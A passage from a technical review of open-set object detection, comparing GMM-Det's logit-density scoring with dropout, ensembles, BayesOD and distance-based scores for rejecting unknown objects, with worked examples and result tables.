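| (9, −1) | 0.99995 | −17.8 | −18.2 |

All three confidences are above 0.99, so no practical confidence threshold would separate these boxes, but the density does. With one component and a threshold of −5, GMM-Det would keep (4.5, −4.2) and reject the other two. It would reject (9, −1) even though this detection has the highest confidence and the largest logit, so the energy score would rate it as the most likely to be known. In GMM-Det, logits that are too large for the class lower the density, just as logits that are too small do.

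Rejecting (2, −4) may be right or wrong, depending on the object. Cows photographed from behind might regularly produce logits near (2.5, −3.5). The training data would then contain a small cluster there, and expectation-maximisation could fit a component to it. This would raise the log-density of (2, −4) from −6.8 to −3.3, high enough for the cow to be accepted.

The same component also causes the detector to accept unknown objects. If a sheep produces the logits (2.3, −3.9), the component raises its log-density from −6.1 to −3.1, and the detector accepts it as a cow. A mixture can't accept the unusual cows in a region of logit space and reject the sheep there. Extra components therefore help only where unusual known objects outnumber unknown ones.

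### Whether unknown objects fall in low-density regions

GMM-Det can flag the sheep only if the sheep's logits lie where those of cows and other known objects rarely do. Many researchers assume that unknown objects meet this condition. Han and colleagues call it a "consensus" that unknown objects lie in low-density regions, and *Wasserstein Distance-based Expansion of Low-Density Latent Regions for Unknown Class Detection* (2024) calls it a "widely recognised principle".

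The assumption that unknown objects fall far from the known class centres holds often enough for GMM-Det to reach an AUROC of 0.93 with Faster R-CNN on the VOC split. But neither the anchor loss nor the classification loss depends on how the detector responds to unknown objects such as sheep. Training the detector to move cows towards the cow centre may also move sheep there, because the same layers process both.

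In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect dogs as unknown. A density-style score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training did not require the network to tell cats from dogs, just as training on VOC does not require a detector to tell horses from zebras. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the classifier's logits could not have recovered a difference that was missing from its features.

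The same study tried to measure how much of this error is unavoidable. For each of four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of known and unknown images. Rejection methods normally have no unknown images to learn from, but even with them the classifier could not cleanly separate the known images from the harder sets of unknown ones. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is slightly overstated, because a curved boundary, such as the one a Gaussian mixture draws, might separate some images that a flat one cannot. The result still makes it unlikely that a better density model alone would solve the problem.

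Dogs and cats are hard to tell apart, but unknown objects that look nothing like the known classes are usually easier to detect. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based scores detect such objects "without difficulty". These scores do poorly on unknown classes from the same kind of images as the training data, such as the sheep in a field of cows.

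*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that applies directly to logits. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe most rejection methods as detecting the absence of familiar features. In their account, small weights suppress features that do not help the network choose between known classes, such as the zebra's stripes. GMM-Det uses only the values that remain after this suppression. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that combining values from before and after suppression helped image classifiers reject unknown classes.

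Han and colleagues change the detector's training to make unknown objects more likely to fall outside the clusters of known classes. They add a small network that turns each box's features into 128 numbers, and a loss that pulls boxes of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Known classes then occupy less space, which should leave more for unknown ones. A two-dimensional map of the detector's features shows most unknown objects outside the known clusters, but this is weak evidence because the mapping technique, t-SNE, distorts distances and densities. The detector's lower error counts are better evidence, but it also learns a separate "unknown" output, so the improvement can't be attributed to compact clusters alone.

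Tighter clusters may also make unknown objects harder to reject. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without CenterLoss, which pulls the features of each class towards a learned centre. CenterLoss improved accuracy on the known classes but lowered the average AUROC for rejecting unknown images from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray attributes the drop to overly tight clusters reducing the margins between classes and distorting the covariances the rejection score relies on.

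This result gives some reason to doubt GMM-Det but doesn't refute it. The drop was small, and CenterLoss acts on features and uses moving centres, while the anchor loss acts on logits and uses fixed ones. Ray also removed the CIFAR-100 classes that correspond closely to CIFAR-10 classes before testing, so the experiment provides little evidence about unknown objects that closely resemble known ones.

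### How well the mixtures describe known objects

GMM-Det will reject known objects if a mixture describes its class badly. This is more likely for difficult objects, because GMM-Det only collects logits from detections with a confidence of at least 0.7. A snow-covered car that the detector labels correctly with a confidence of 0.6 is left out of the car collection. If few snow-covered cars reach 0.7, the car mixture has a low density where their logits lie, and GMM-Det will wrongly flag another correctly detected snow-covered car as unknown.

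The collected logits also come from images that the detector was trained on. Training has pulled the objects in those images towards their class centres, and new objects of the same class will probably lie farther out, so the mixture is too narrow for new images. Choosing the threshold on separate validation images partly compensates by lowering the threshold, but this also admits more unknown objects.

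Having many classes makes the fit harder. With 50 known classes, one Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix has 50 numbers in its mean and 1,275 in its covariance. A mixture of five needs more than 6,600 numbers for a single class, and a few hundred detections are too few to estimate them reliably. A component may also shrink onto a handful of nearly identical vectors, where its density becomes very high. The anchor loss should reduce these problems, because compact clusters need fewer components.

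Even with a perfect fit, GMM-Det could not identify which directions matter most for finding unknown objects. A covariance matrix describes how known objects vary, and unknown objects may differ from them in any direction. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation on Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a class mean in units of the class's own spread. Keeping only the directions that best distinguished a given set of unknown images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one set made the results worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which unknown objects will appear can't choose them in advance.

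### What misclassified objects can stand in for

Work on image classification gives some support for using misclassified known objects to represent unknown ones. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) used the mistakes of a CIFAR-10 classifier to choose a rejection threshold. The detection error changed with the threshold in much the same way for misclassified images as for images from outside CIFAR-10, and the paper calls the mistakes a "conservative proxy". Miller and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified objects "do not optimally represent unknown objects", but they obtained good results with them.

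Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether the object belongs to any known class, which suggests when the substitution will fail. A horse labelled as a cow often involves the first kind of uncertainty, with logits somewhere between the two class centres. A sheep belongs to neither class, but it may look enough like a cow to leave no doubt between cow and horse.

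In the worked example, a misclassified horse might have the logits (1, 0) and a cow confidence of 0.73. Its log-density is about −22.3 with one cow component and −10.3 with two, so a threshold of −5 rejects it either way. Only the two-component model accepts the unusual cow at (2, −4), so it is clearly better on these two detections. But it also accepts the sheep at (2.3, −3.9), which the single-component model rejects, and that sheep does not appear in the validation images. Validating with misclassified objects can therefore show the benefit of an extra component but miss the unknown objects it wrongly accepts.

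They carry the same risk when a developer uses them to set the threshold. If most mistakes lie between classes, where the density is very low, a lenient threshold will reject nearly all of them. But sheep closer to the cow centre will still pass, so the open-set error rate will be higher than the developer intended.

### Why low density is not a probability of being unknown

A log-density of −6.8 is low in the two-class example. For a detector with 15 known classes and unit covariance, it is above the highest log-density a single component can reach, which is −13.8 at its centre. Scores from detectors with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable.

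A point can also have high density without being typical of the known data. In many dimensions, nearly all points drawn from a Gaussian lie well away from its centre, at about 3.9 standard deviations in 15 dimensions. A sheep whose logits landed on the cow centre would therefore score higher than almost every real cow. One proposed remedy is to accept only points whose log-density is close to the average for known data, which rejects unusually high values as well as low ones.

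Densities can also differ between classes within one detector. Suppose, in two dimensions again, that cow logits have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction and person logits have one of 2. The person density has a lower peak because it spreads over a larger area. Using the same log-density threshold of −4 for both classes would reject 3% of correctly detected cows and 46% of correctly detected people.

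Mahalanobis distance would treat the two classes alike, because it measures the distance to each class in that class's own standard deviations. pytorch-ood, a software library for rejection methods, includes a detector that fits one Gaussian per class to the features (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*). Its documentation gives the negative log-likelihood of a mixture as the score, but the code returns the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance, divided by the number of dimensions. According to a comment in the code, this preserves the ranking, but the example of cows and people shows that it generally does not.

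Turning a density into a probability takes two more quantities: the share u of detections that are unknown objects, and the density q(l) of unknown objects at the same point. If p(l) is the density of known objects, Bayes' rule gives

P(unknown | l) = u q(l) / (u q(l) + (1 − u) p(l))

For the logits (2, −4) and one cow component, p is about 0.0011, a log-density of −6.8. The probability that this detection is an unknown object also depends on q and on the share of detections that are unknown. Suppose unknown objects are spread evenly over a square of logit space 20 units wide, so that q is 1/400. The probability is then 21% if 10% of detections are unknown objects, and 70% if half are. If many of the unknown objects are instead sheep with logits near this point, so that q is 0.04, the probability is 81% even when only 10% of detections are unknown.

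GMM-Det estimates neither u nor q. Ranking detections by p alone would be ideal if q were the same everywhere, so using a density threshold amounts to assuming that unknown objects are spread evenly over logit space. But a spread that is even in one set of coordinates can be uneven in another. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that this dependence on coordinates undermines density thresholds even when the density estimate is exact.

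Their argument rests on the rule for changing variables. If an invertible function f maps each point x to f(x), the density at f(x) is the density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches space around x. Density therefore rises where f squeezes points together.

A sigmoid is such a function. Suppose the cow logits of real cows follow a Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Logits of 3 and 7 then have the same density, 0.054. The sigmoid turns them into confidences of 0.953 and 0.999, and because it squeezes large logits together, the densities become about 1.2 and 59. No information is lost, but the logit of 3 now looks about fifty times as unusual as the logit of 7. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable function can even give every point the same density, so that a threshold can't single out any of them.

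GMM-Det's anchor loss measures distances in logit space and trains known objects to cluster there, which is a reason to expect a Gaussian mixture to describe them well in that space. This clustering does not show that unknown objects are spread evenly there. The ratio q/p does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing them divides both densities by the same factor, but estimating q requires examples of unknown objects or an assumption about where they lie.

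## How density compares with dropout and ensembles

GMM-Det needs only one run of the detector per image. Earlier methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty make several predictions per image, each with different network weights, and measure how much the predictions differ. They rely on many settings of the weights fitting the training data about equally well. Those settings should give similar predictions for cows, because all of them were fitted to labelled cows, but may give different predictions for sheep, which had no labels in training.

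### Turning disagreement into uncertainty

Monte Carlo dropout gets its different predictions from a single trained detector. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, often half of those in a layer, and chooses new ones at every training step. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each run over the same image (a pass) uses a different random part of the network. Averaging the softmax confidences s_t over T passes approximates the prediction of a Bayesian network, which would average over all plausible weights:

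p(class | image, training data) ≈ (1/T) Σ_t s_t

A deep ensemble consists of several detectors of the same design. Developers train each one from different random starting weights, with the training images in a different order, and then average their outputs in the same way.

The rejection score is usually the highest averaged confidence or the entropy of the averaged confidences. Suppose the cow and horse detector makes four passes over three objects and always splits all its confidence between cow and horse.

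| Object | Cow confidence in four passes | Average | Entropy of average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first sheep | 0.98, 0.40, 0.90, 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| second sheep | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| blurred cow | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

The last column is the entropy of the average minus the average of the four separate entropies. It is zero when all passes agree exactly.

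A single pass might have classified the first sheep as a cow with a confidence of 0.98. Averaging over passes lowers this to 0.70, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects the box. For the second sheep, all four passes give the same wrong class, so the average stays at 0.98, and more passes of the same kind would not change it.

The passes can agree like this because dropout passes all use parts of the same network, and ensemble members are trained on the same images. They may therefore all fail to use the same features that distinguish sheep from cows. GMM-Det could still flag the second sheep if its logits were unusual for a cow, such as by being too large. But it could miss the first sheep if a pass without dropout placed the logits near the cow centre. Density and disagreement can therefore catch different errors.

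The blurred cow has the same average as the first sheep, but the cow's passes agree and its uncertainty is aleatoric. Only the disagreement column distinguishes the two, so a system that uses the averaged confidence or its entropy would reject both.

### Merging boxes from different passes

Averaging confidences over several passes is simple for an image classifier, which returns one set per pass. A detector's boxes vary in number and shift slightly from pass to pass, so a method has to group the boxes that belong to the same object before averaging them. *Evaluating Merging Strategies* and the other early studies used SSD, a one-stage detector with a background class. In an example from *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, one pass of SSD returned 9 detections and 42 passes returned 393, which the method sorted into 29 groups.

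That method put boxes in the same group only if their IoU was at least 0.95. For two boxes 100 pixels wide, this allows a sideways shift of about 2.5 pixels. A minimum of 0.8 often merged boxes from different objects in cluttered scenes. The stricter rule splits the boxes of one object into several groups. The researchers preferred this because groups are easier to join in later processing than to separate.

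Both kinds of grouping mistake affect the uncertainty. If a sheep's boxes are grouped with those of a cow beside it, the cow's average confidence may fall far enough to cause a false alarm. If one object's boxes are split across several groups, each average covers only a few passes.

Applying non-maximum suppression to the pooled boxes would not solve this, because the first sheep would keep its highest confidence, 0.98. *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022), which describes a detector with several sets of outputs for three-dimensional laser scans, groups the boxes and accepts a group only if more than half of the sets contributed to it. This rule accounts for how many sets detected an object, which averaging ignores. If three of ten passes label a sheep as a cow with 0.9 confidence and the other seven return nothing, the average over the returned boxes is still 0.9.

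Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, measured how much the merging rule matters. They made 20 dropout passes with an SSD trained on VOC and paired four clustering methods with several measures of box similarity. Their main metric, uncertainty error, is the average of the share of correct detections rejected and the share of wrong detections accepted, at the best possible threshold. The merging rules differed by up to 3.3 percentage points in uncertainty error and 5.3 points in mAP, and some gave a lower mAP than ordinary SSD.

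The best rule grouped boxes only if they had an IoU of at least 0.95 and the same label. This is surprising, because requiring the same label hides some of the disagreement between passes. In the example above, the pass that favoured horse would go into a separate group, and the first sheep's average cow confidence would rise from 0.70 to 0.80. But the rule also separates different objects that overlap, and that mattered more in these tests.

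The benefit of dropout also depended on the unknown objects. On 2,899 underwater images, which look nothing like VOC images, the best rule reduced the uncertainty error from 16.2% to 9.9%. On 918 COCO images without any VOC class, it reduced the error from 23.5% to 17.8%. A weaker clustering method lowered the error to 12.7% on the underwater images but only to 22.7% on the COCO images, hardly better than ordinary SSD.

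*BayesOD* (Harakeh, Smart and Waslander, 2019) averages RetinaNet's predictions for each anchor over ten dropout passes. The anchors are in the same places in every pass, so the method doesn't have to match boxes between passes. It then groups the anchors whose boxes overlap and combines all their predictions instead of applying non-maximum suppression.

BayesOD combines the labels by sampling 30 from each anchor's averaged confidences and counting them. Suppose two anchors cover a sheep, one with confidences of 0.9 for cow and 0.1 for horse, the other with 0.4 and 0.6. The first contributes about 27 cow labels and 3 horse labels, and the second about 12 and 18. Together they give about 39 cow labels out of 60, so the cow confidence is about 0.65 (ignoring a weak prior that BayesOD adds to the counts). The combined confidences can therefore reflect disagreement between neighbouring anchors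 as well as between passes.

### Does dropout help a detector reject unknown objects?

*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* provides the main evidence for dropout. It tested an SSD detector, fine-tuned on COCO, on 30,000 computer-generated images of indoor scenes containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of them unknown to the detector. It compared ordinary SSD, SSD with a threshold on the entropy of a single pass, and SSD with dropout and a threshold on the entropy of the averaged confidences. Compared with ordinary SSD, dropout raised recall by 12.3 percentage points at equal precision and raised precision by 15.1 points at equal recall.

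Its effect on open-set errors depended on the entropy threshold the researchers set. They summarised precision and recall with the F1 score, which is high only when both are high.

| Detector and threshold | F1 score | Open-set errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| Single-pass entropy, best F1 | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| Dropout, 10 passes, same F1 as ordinary SSD | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| Dropout, 10 passes, best F1 | 0.270 | 20,991 |
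| Dropout, 42 passes, best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |

With a strict threshold, ten dropout passes cut errors by more than half compared with ordinary SSD. Single-pass entropy cut them by almost a third without extra passes, so only part of dropout's reduction comes from repeating the prediction. With the threshold that gave the best F1 score, dropout increased the number of errors, because the extra passes found more unknown objects as well as more known ones. The counts also include duplicates, since the strict merging rule often leaves several groups for one object.

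The same study tested 75 images from a robot on a university campus. In one image, ordinary SSD correctly detected people twice and labelled a drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times. A threshold on single-pass entropy removed both correct detections and kept two of the refrigerator detections. With dropout, the same threshold kept one correct detection of a person and removed every refrigerator detection.

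According to the GMM-Det paper, Dhamija and colleagues found the opposite with Faster R-CNN, where dropout made open-set performance worse. In *Benchmarking Sampling-based Probabilistic Object Detectors* (2019), Miller, Sunderhauf and colleagues compared dropout with ensembles in SSD and Faster R-CNN and found that ensembles performed better.

Harakeh and colleagues also doubt that dropout measures epistemic uncertainty well in detectors. On COCO, the full BayesOD had an uncertainty error of 24.1% when it used class entropy to separate correct detections from wrong ones. A version with a single pass and no dropout had an error of 25.6%, so nine further passes reduced the error by only 1.5 points. For uncertainty about the position of the box, removing dropout reduced the error from 30.2% to 29.0%. These tests did not separate errors on unknown objects, such as sheep, from other errors, so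 they do not show how much dropout helps with unknown objects.

### The GMM-Det experiments

The GMM-Det paper compared density with dropout and ensembles. Miller and colleagues used Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both with a 50-layer backbone. Their ensembles had five members, and BayesOD, the dropout-based method, made ten passes. They tested BayesOD only on RetinaNet because dropout had worsened Faster R-CNN's performance in earlier work. For every method except GMM-Det, they tried both the highest class confidence and entropy as the rejection score.

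The five classes held out of VOC were potted plant, sheep, sofa, train and television. Miller and colleagues removed images containing these classes from both the training and validation sets, and measured ordinary accuracy on the test images without them.

Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the split so that the share of labelled objects each known class keeps is at least the share of classes that are known. With 15 of 20 classes known, each should keep at least 75% of its labelled objects. The COCO split has 50 of 80 classes known, so the minimum is 62.5%. They note that some classes will fall short of this in datasets with many related classes.

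The robot test used 6,000 labelled images from iCubWorld Transformations, a dataset collected by the humanoid robot iCub while a person held objects in front of it, turning them and moving them nearer and farther away. Body lotion, book, ring binder, flower, mug and soda bottle counted as known, and wallet, pencil case, hair clip and sprayer as unknown. iCubWorld had too few labelled images to train a detector, so Miller and colleagues used detectors trained on all of COCO and fitted mixtures only to cup, book, potted plant and bottle. They considered only detections of the object in the person's hand.

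The unknown objects in this set-up were not necessarily new to the detector. COCO's training images may contain unlabelled wallets or pencil cases, which would be known unknowns under Miller and colleagues' definition. The robot test is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar viewpoints and surroundings than about unseen classes.

### How many correct detections survive

Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the TPR at an OSR of 5%.

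| Detector and method | VOC | COCO | iCubWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, confidence | 0.861 / 47.2% | 0.876 / 57.1% | 0.773 / 30.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, entropy | 0.874 / 48.7% | 0.903 / 59.6% | 0.800 / 33.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, ensemble confidence | 0.870 / 53.8% | 0.884 / 57.9% | 0.756 / 33.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, ensemble entropy | 0.879 / 55.0% | 0.906 / 60.0% | 0.771 / 32.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, GMM-Det | 0.931 / 70.2% | 0.924 / 69.5% | 0.896 / 54.7% |
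| RetinaNet, confidence | 0.818 / 31.8% | 0.839 / 51.2% | 0.732 / 31.1% |
| RetinaNet, entropy | 0.814 / 22.2% | 0.801 / 40.3% | 0.766 / 30.2% |
| RetinaNet, ensemble confidence | 0.830 / 34.8% | 0.844 / 51.2% | 0.720 / 32.0% |
| RetinaNet, ensemble entropy | 0.797 / 21.7% | 0.778 / 37.7% | 0.736 / 28.7% |
| RetinaNet, BayesOD confidence | 0.844 / 41.8% | 0.854 / 55.0% | 0.710 / 29.5% |
| RetinaNet, BayesOD entropy | 0.782 / 27.5% | 0.871 / 58.0% | 0.808 / 35.5% |
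| RetinaNet, GMM-Det | 0.873 / 53.1% | 0.910 / 68.2% | 0.922 / 57.3% |

GMM-Det had the highest AUROC and TPR in all six comparisons. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, it lost about 30 of every 100 correct detections when rejecting 95% of the open-set errors, compared with 45 for the ensemble and 51 for single-detector entropy. Its TPR exceeded that of the next best method by between 9.5 percentage points, for Faster R-CNN on COCO, and 21.8 points, for RetinaNet on the robot images.

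Density's advantage sometimes looks smaller when measured by AUROC. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, GMM-Det scored 0.924 and ensemble entropy 0.906, although their TPRs differed by 9.5 points. The two methods differ mostly on the open-set errors with the highest confidence, which density can flag even when every ensemble member is confident. These errors largely determine the TPR at an OSR of 5% but have less effect on AUROC, which averages over all thresholds.

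The ensembles improved results surprisingly little. On COCO, using five Faster R-CNN detectors raised the TPR of entropy from 59.6% to 60.0%, and on the robot images it lowered the TPR. The ensembles helped more on VOC, raising it from 48.7% to 55.0%. The gains may be small because all five detectors agree on the wrong class in many of the remaining errors, as with the second sheep. We can't confirm this from the table because it doesn't include the detectors' separate predictions.

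Neither confidence nor entropy was consistently better for the repeated-prediction methods. BayesOD did better with confidence on VOC and with entropy on COCO and the robot images. A developer would have to choose one in advance, so comparing GMM-Det with the better of the two on each dataset favours the older methods.

Training with the anchor loss can change how many open-set errors a detector makes, so error rates for different detectors can be based on different totals. GMM-Det's advantage also holds in absolute counts. When Miller and colleagues allowed at most 100 open-set errors on the COCO split, GMM-Det kept 1,720 more correct detections than ordinary Faster R-CNN and 3,797 more than ordinary RetinaNet.

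### Time per frame and accuracy on known classes

Miller and colleagues measured speed on an NVIDIA Titan V graphics card.

| Method | Faster R-CNN, ms per frame | RetinaNet, ms per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 35.6 | 44.1 |
| GMM-Det | 38.9 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of five | 208.3 | 217.4 |
| BayesOD, ten passes | not tested | 357.1 |

GMM-Det added 3.3 milliseconds to Faster R-CNN's processing time and 6.7 milliseconds to RetinaNet's, because RetinaNet usually returned more detections to score. Faster R-CNN with GMM-Det ran at nearly 26 frames per second, which is fast enough for many robots, while the ensemble ran at fewer than five frames per second.

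The time added by repeated prediction depends on the implementation, though. Harakeh and colleagues reported that BayesOD was about four times slower than single-pass methods, while in Miller and colleagues' test it was eight times slower than RetinaNet. If dropout affects only the last layers, a program can store the output of the earlier layers and repeat only the rest. According to slides from the chip designer Arm (2021), this kept the inference time of a YOLO detector with dropout to twice the normal figure. An ensemble can't share layers in this way, but a developer willing to pay for more hardware can avoid a fivefold delay by running its members at the same time on separate processors.

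Density scoring also has a drawback before deployment, because GMM-Det requires training the detector with the anchor loss, which can change its accuracy on known classes. The table below shows this accuracy as mAP with a minimum IoU of 0.5. For the images that include unknown objects, Miller and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it left 20% as many open-set errors as the ordinary detector made.

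| Detector and method | VOC, known only | VOC, with unknown | COCO, known only | COCO, with unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 74.1 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 41.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ensemble | 74.4 | 52.8 | 51.6 | 38.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, GMM-Det | 73.0 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 41.6 |
| RetinaNet, ordinary | 76.4 | 50.1 | 55.0 | 42.9 |
| RetinaNet, ensemble | 75.8 | 53.4 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| RetinaNet, BayesOD | 80.2 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 42.6 |
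| RetinaNet, GMM-Det | 78.3 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 45.7 |

On known classes, GMM-Det raised RetinaNet's mAP but slightly lowered Faster R-CNN's, mainly because that detector found fewer objects. On images with unknown objects, GMM-Det improved on the ordinary detector in all four cases. On VOC, however, BayesOD had a higher mAP than GMM-Det both with and without unknown objects. BayesOD was worse at separating open-set errors from correct detections, but it started from a more accurate set of detections.

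All the methods lost a large part of their mAP on the images with unknown objects. Rejecting most open-set errors also removes correct detections, and each one becomes a missed object in the mAP calculation.

### What the mixtures and the anchor loss contribute

Miller and colleagues also ran an ablation study, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time to see how much it contributes. Scores from the mixtures separated open-set errors from correct detections better than any other score they tried. Scores from a single spherical Gaussian per class did markedly worse.

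Replacing a mixture with one spherical Gaussian reduces the number of components and also restricts their shape. A spherical Gaussian has the same width in every direction, while the components of a mixture can be stretched and tilted. Some of the loss in performance may therefore come from the restricted shape rather than from having a single component. Testing one Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix would separate the two effects.

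The anchor loss contributed less than the mixtures. Without the loss, the best mixtures had 14 components for Faster R-CNN and 11 for RetinaNet, instead of five or six. In some cases they scored slightly higher than mixtures trained with it. When Miller and colleagues limited both versions to the same small number of components, the version with the anchor loss was always better.

The anchor loss also made the number of mixture components less important. Between 3 and 15 components, the AUROC varied by at most 1.6% with the anchor loss and by up to 4.1% without it. This matters because a developer can't tune the number on unknown objects. A developer who can't retrain a detector may still do almost as well by fitting larger mixtures to its existing logits, provided there are enough correct detections to fit them.

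### How far the results carry over

Miller and colleagues ran their experiments in 2021 on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which were standard detectors at the time but date from 2017 or earlier. They did not test a transformer detector such as DETR. A newer detector may arrange its logits differently, and the anchor loss may affect its accuracy in other ways.

The tests also cover few kinds of unknown object, with five classes for VOC, thirty for COCO and four for the robot. In COCO's usual class order, the held-out classes run from broccoli to toothbrush and include food, furniture and household devices but no animals or vehicles, so the COCO results provide little evidence about unknown animals that resemble known ones. The VOC split does include unknown classes that resemble known ones, such as sheep, which resemble cows, and trains, which resemble buses, but five classes can't represent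 everything a robot might encounter.

The TPR figures at an OSR of 5% assume an ideal threshold, chosen using the test set's own open-set errors so that exactly 5% of them are kept. A deployed system can't set its threshold this way, and one set on validation images might keep 2% or 12% of the open-set errors, which would change the TPR. All the methods benefit from assuming an ideal threshold, so their ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The tables also give a single figure per method, without the variation between training runs. Differences of 10 or 20 points are unlikely to be chance, but a difference of 0.02 in AUROC could be.

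Newer methods also use repeated prediction. *Out-of-distribution Object Detection through Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) avoids training several detectors by sampling weights from Gaussians based on a pretrained network. It reports reducing FPR95 by up to 8.19% and raising AUROC by up to 13.94%, with VOC and BDD100K as training data and COCO as the source of unknown objects. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, apply repeated prediction to stochastic depth, a training technique that skips whole blocks of layers at random. Most modern backbones consist of such blocks, so the technique suits them. GMM-Det outperformed BayesOD and a five-member ensemble, but that does not mean it would also beat these later methods.

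There is no known independent replication of GMM-Det's results or direct comparison with a method from 2025 or 2026, though a wider search might find one. Recent papers often use other baselines. *CODE* (2026) presents a detector that also tries to find unknown objects, and compares its score with energy, the largest logit and entropy. *OOVDet* (2026) cites Han and colleagues' OpenDet and a detector called FOOD as examples of rejection by uncertainty.

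Published figures can't fill this gap, because papers use different test images and metrics. Many later studies report FPR95, while Miller and colleagues report the TPR at a fixed OSR. Their results do set a lower limit on GMM-Det's FPR95. At an OSR of 20%, GMM-Det kept at most 90.7% of correct detections on any dataset, so keeping 95% would let through more than 20% of the open-set errors in every test.

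## Which layer separates known from unknown objects

GMM-Det fits its mixtures to the logits, but a detector can compute a density or distance from the features of any earlier layer in the same way. The choice of layer matters because a later layer cannot recover information that an earlier one has discarded.

### Feature collapse

In the earlier horse and zebra example, the stripe feature had zero weight in every logit but still existed in the layer below. Training may also remove it from that layer. Separating horses from zebras doesn't help a detector trained on VOC, so a layer may end up giving both the same activations. This is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it in two dimensions, using a network trained to separate two clouds of points. When given a grid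 of unrelated points, the network mapped the plane onto a single line, and a point from far outside both clouds landed on one of them.

They also measured the effect of collapse on photographs, using classifiers that ended in a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. One version classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its AUROC for distinguishing them from pictures of house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. A version designed to limit collapse reached 0.959.

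That gap probably overstates the danger of collapse for ordinary detectors. The two versions used different networks, and the loss for this kind of model directly favors collapse, because once the model fits its labels, it can lower the loss further by moving the training features onto a line. A second Gaussian process method, also without protection against collapse, still reached 0.876.

### Distance to a class and distance to a neighbour

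The Mahalanobis score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It describes each class by one Gaussian with its own mean μ_c, while all classes share a covariance matrix Σ, estimated from how training features spread around their class means. The score of a feature vector z is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

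score(z) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose two features measure how horse-like an object's body is and how striped it is. Horses have a mean of (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. An unusual horse at (7, 0) and a zebra at (2, 5) are both 5 units from the mean, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 25/4, or about 6, for the horse and 25/0.25, or 100, for the zebra. The detector rejects the zebra because horses vary so little in stripes, but it can only do this if the layer still contains the stripe feature.

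Sharing one covariance matrix lets every class contribute to its estimate, which helps when some classes have few examples. The theoretical motive for sharing is that Gaussian classes with a common covariance give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians, though they need not. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on a classifier's features and found that no class followed a Gaussian.

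Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from a new vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors. For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50, so a single odd training image near an unknown object can't make it look familiar. The method must store all the training vectors, though fast search software keeps the delay to milliseconds.

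On five sets of unknown images, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. Neither score was better on every set. Mahalanobis distance accepted fewer of the house numbers (9.2%, against 28.0% for the nearest-neighbour score) but more of the images in Places365, a collection of scenes (83.5%, against 47.8%).

The 2018 paper found that earlier layers often separated unknown images better than the last one. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, its score had an FPR95 of 45.5% using the final features and 8.6% using all layers combined. Later studies of image classifiers differ on how general this is. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that a single intermediate layer gives "at best, marginal and inconsistent improvements" over the final one. It tested confidence-based scores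 in a zero-shot setting, where the network has not been trained on the specific list of known classes, so its last layer may have discarded less information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that the best layer varied between sets of unknown images. Adding intermediate layers improved detection with a nearest-neighbour score but sometimes worsened it with a variant of Mahalanobis distance.

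### Training the features to keep their distances

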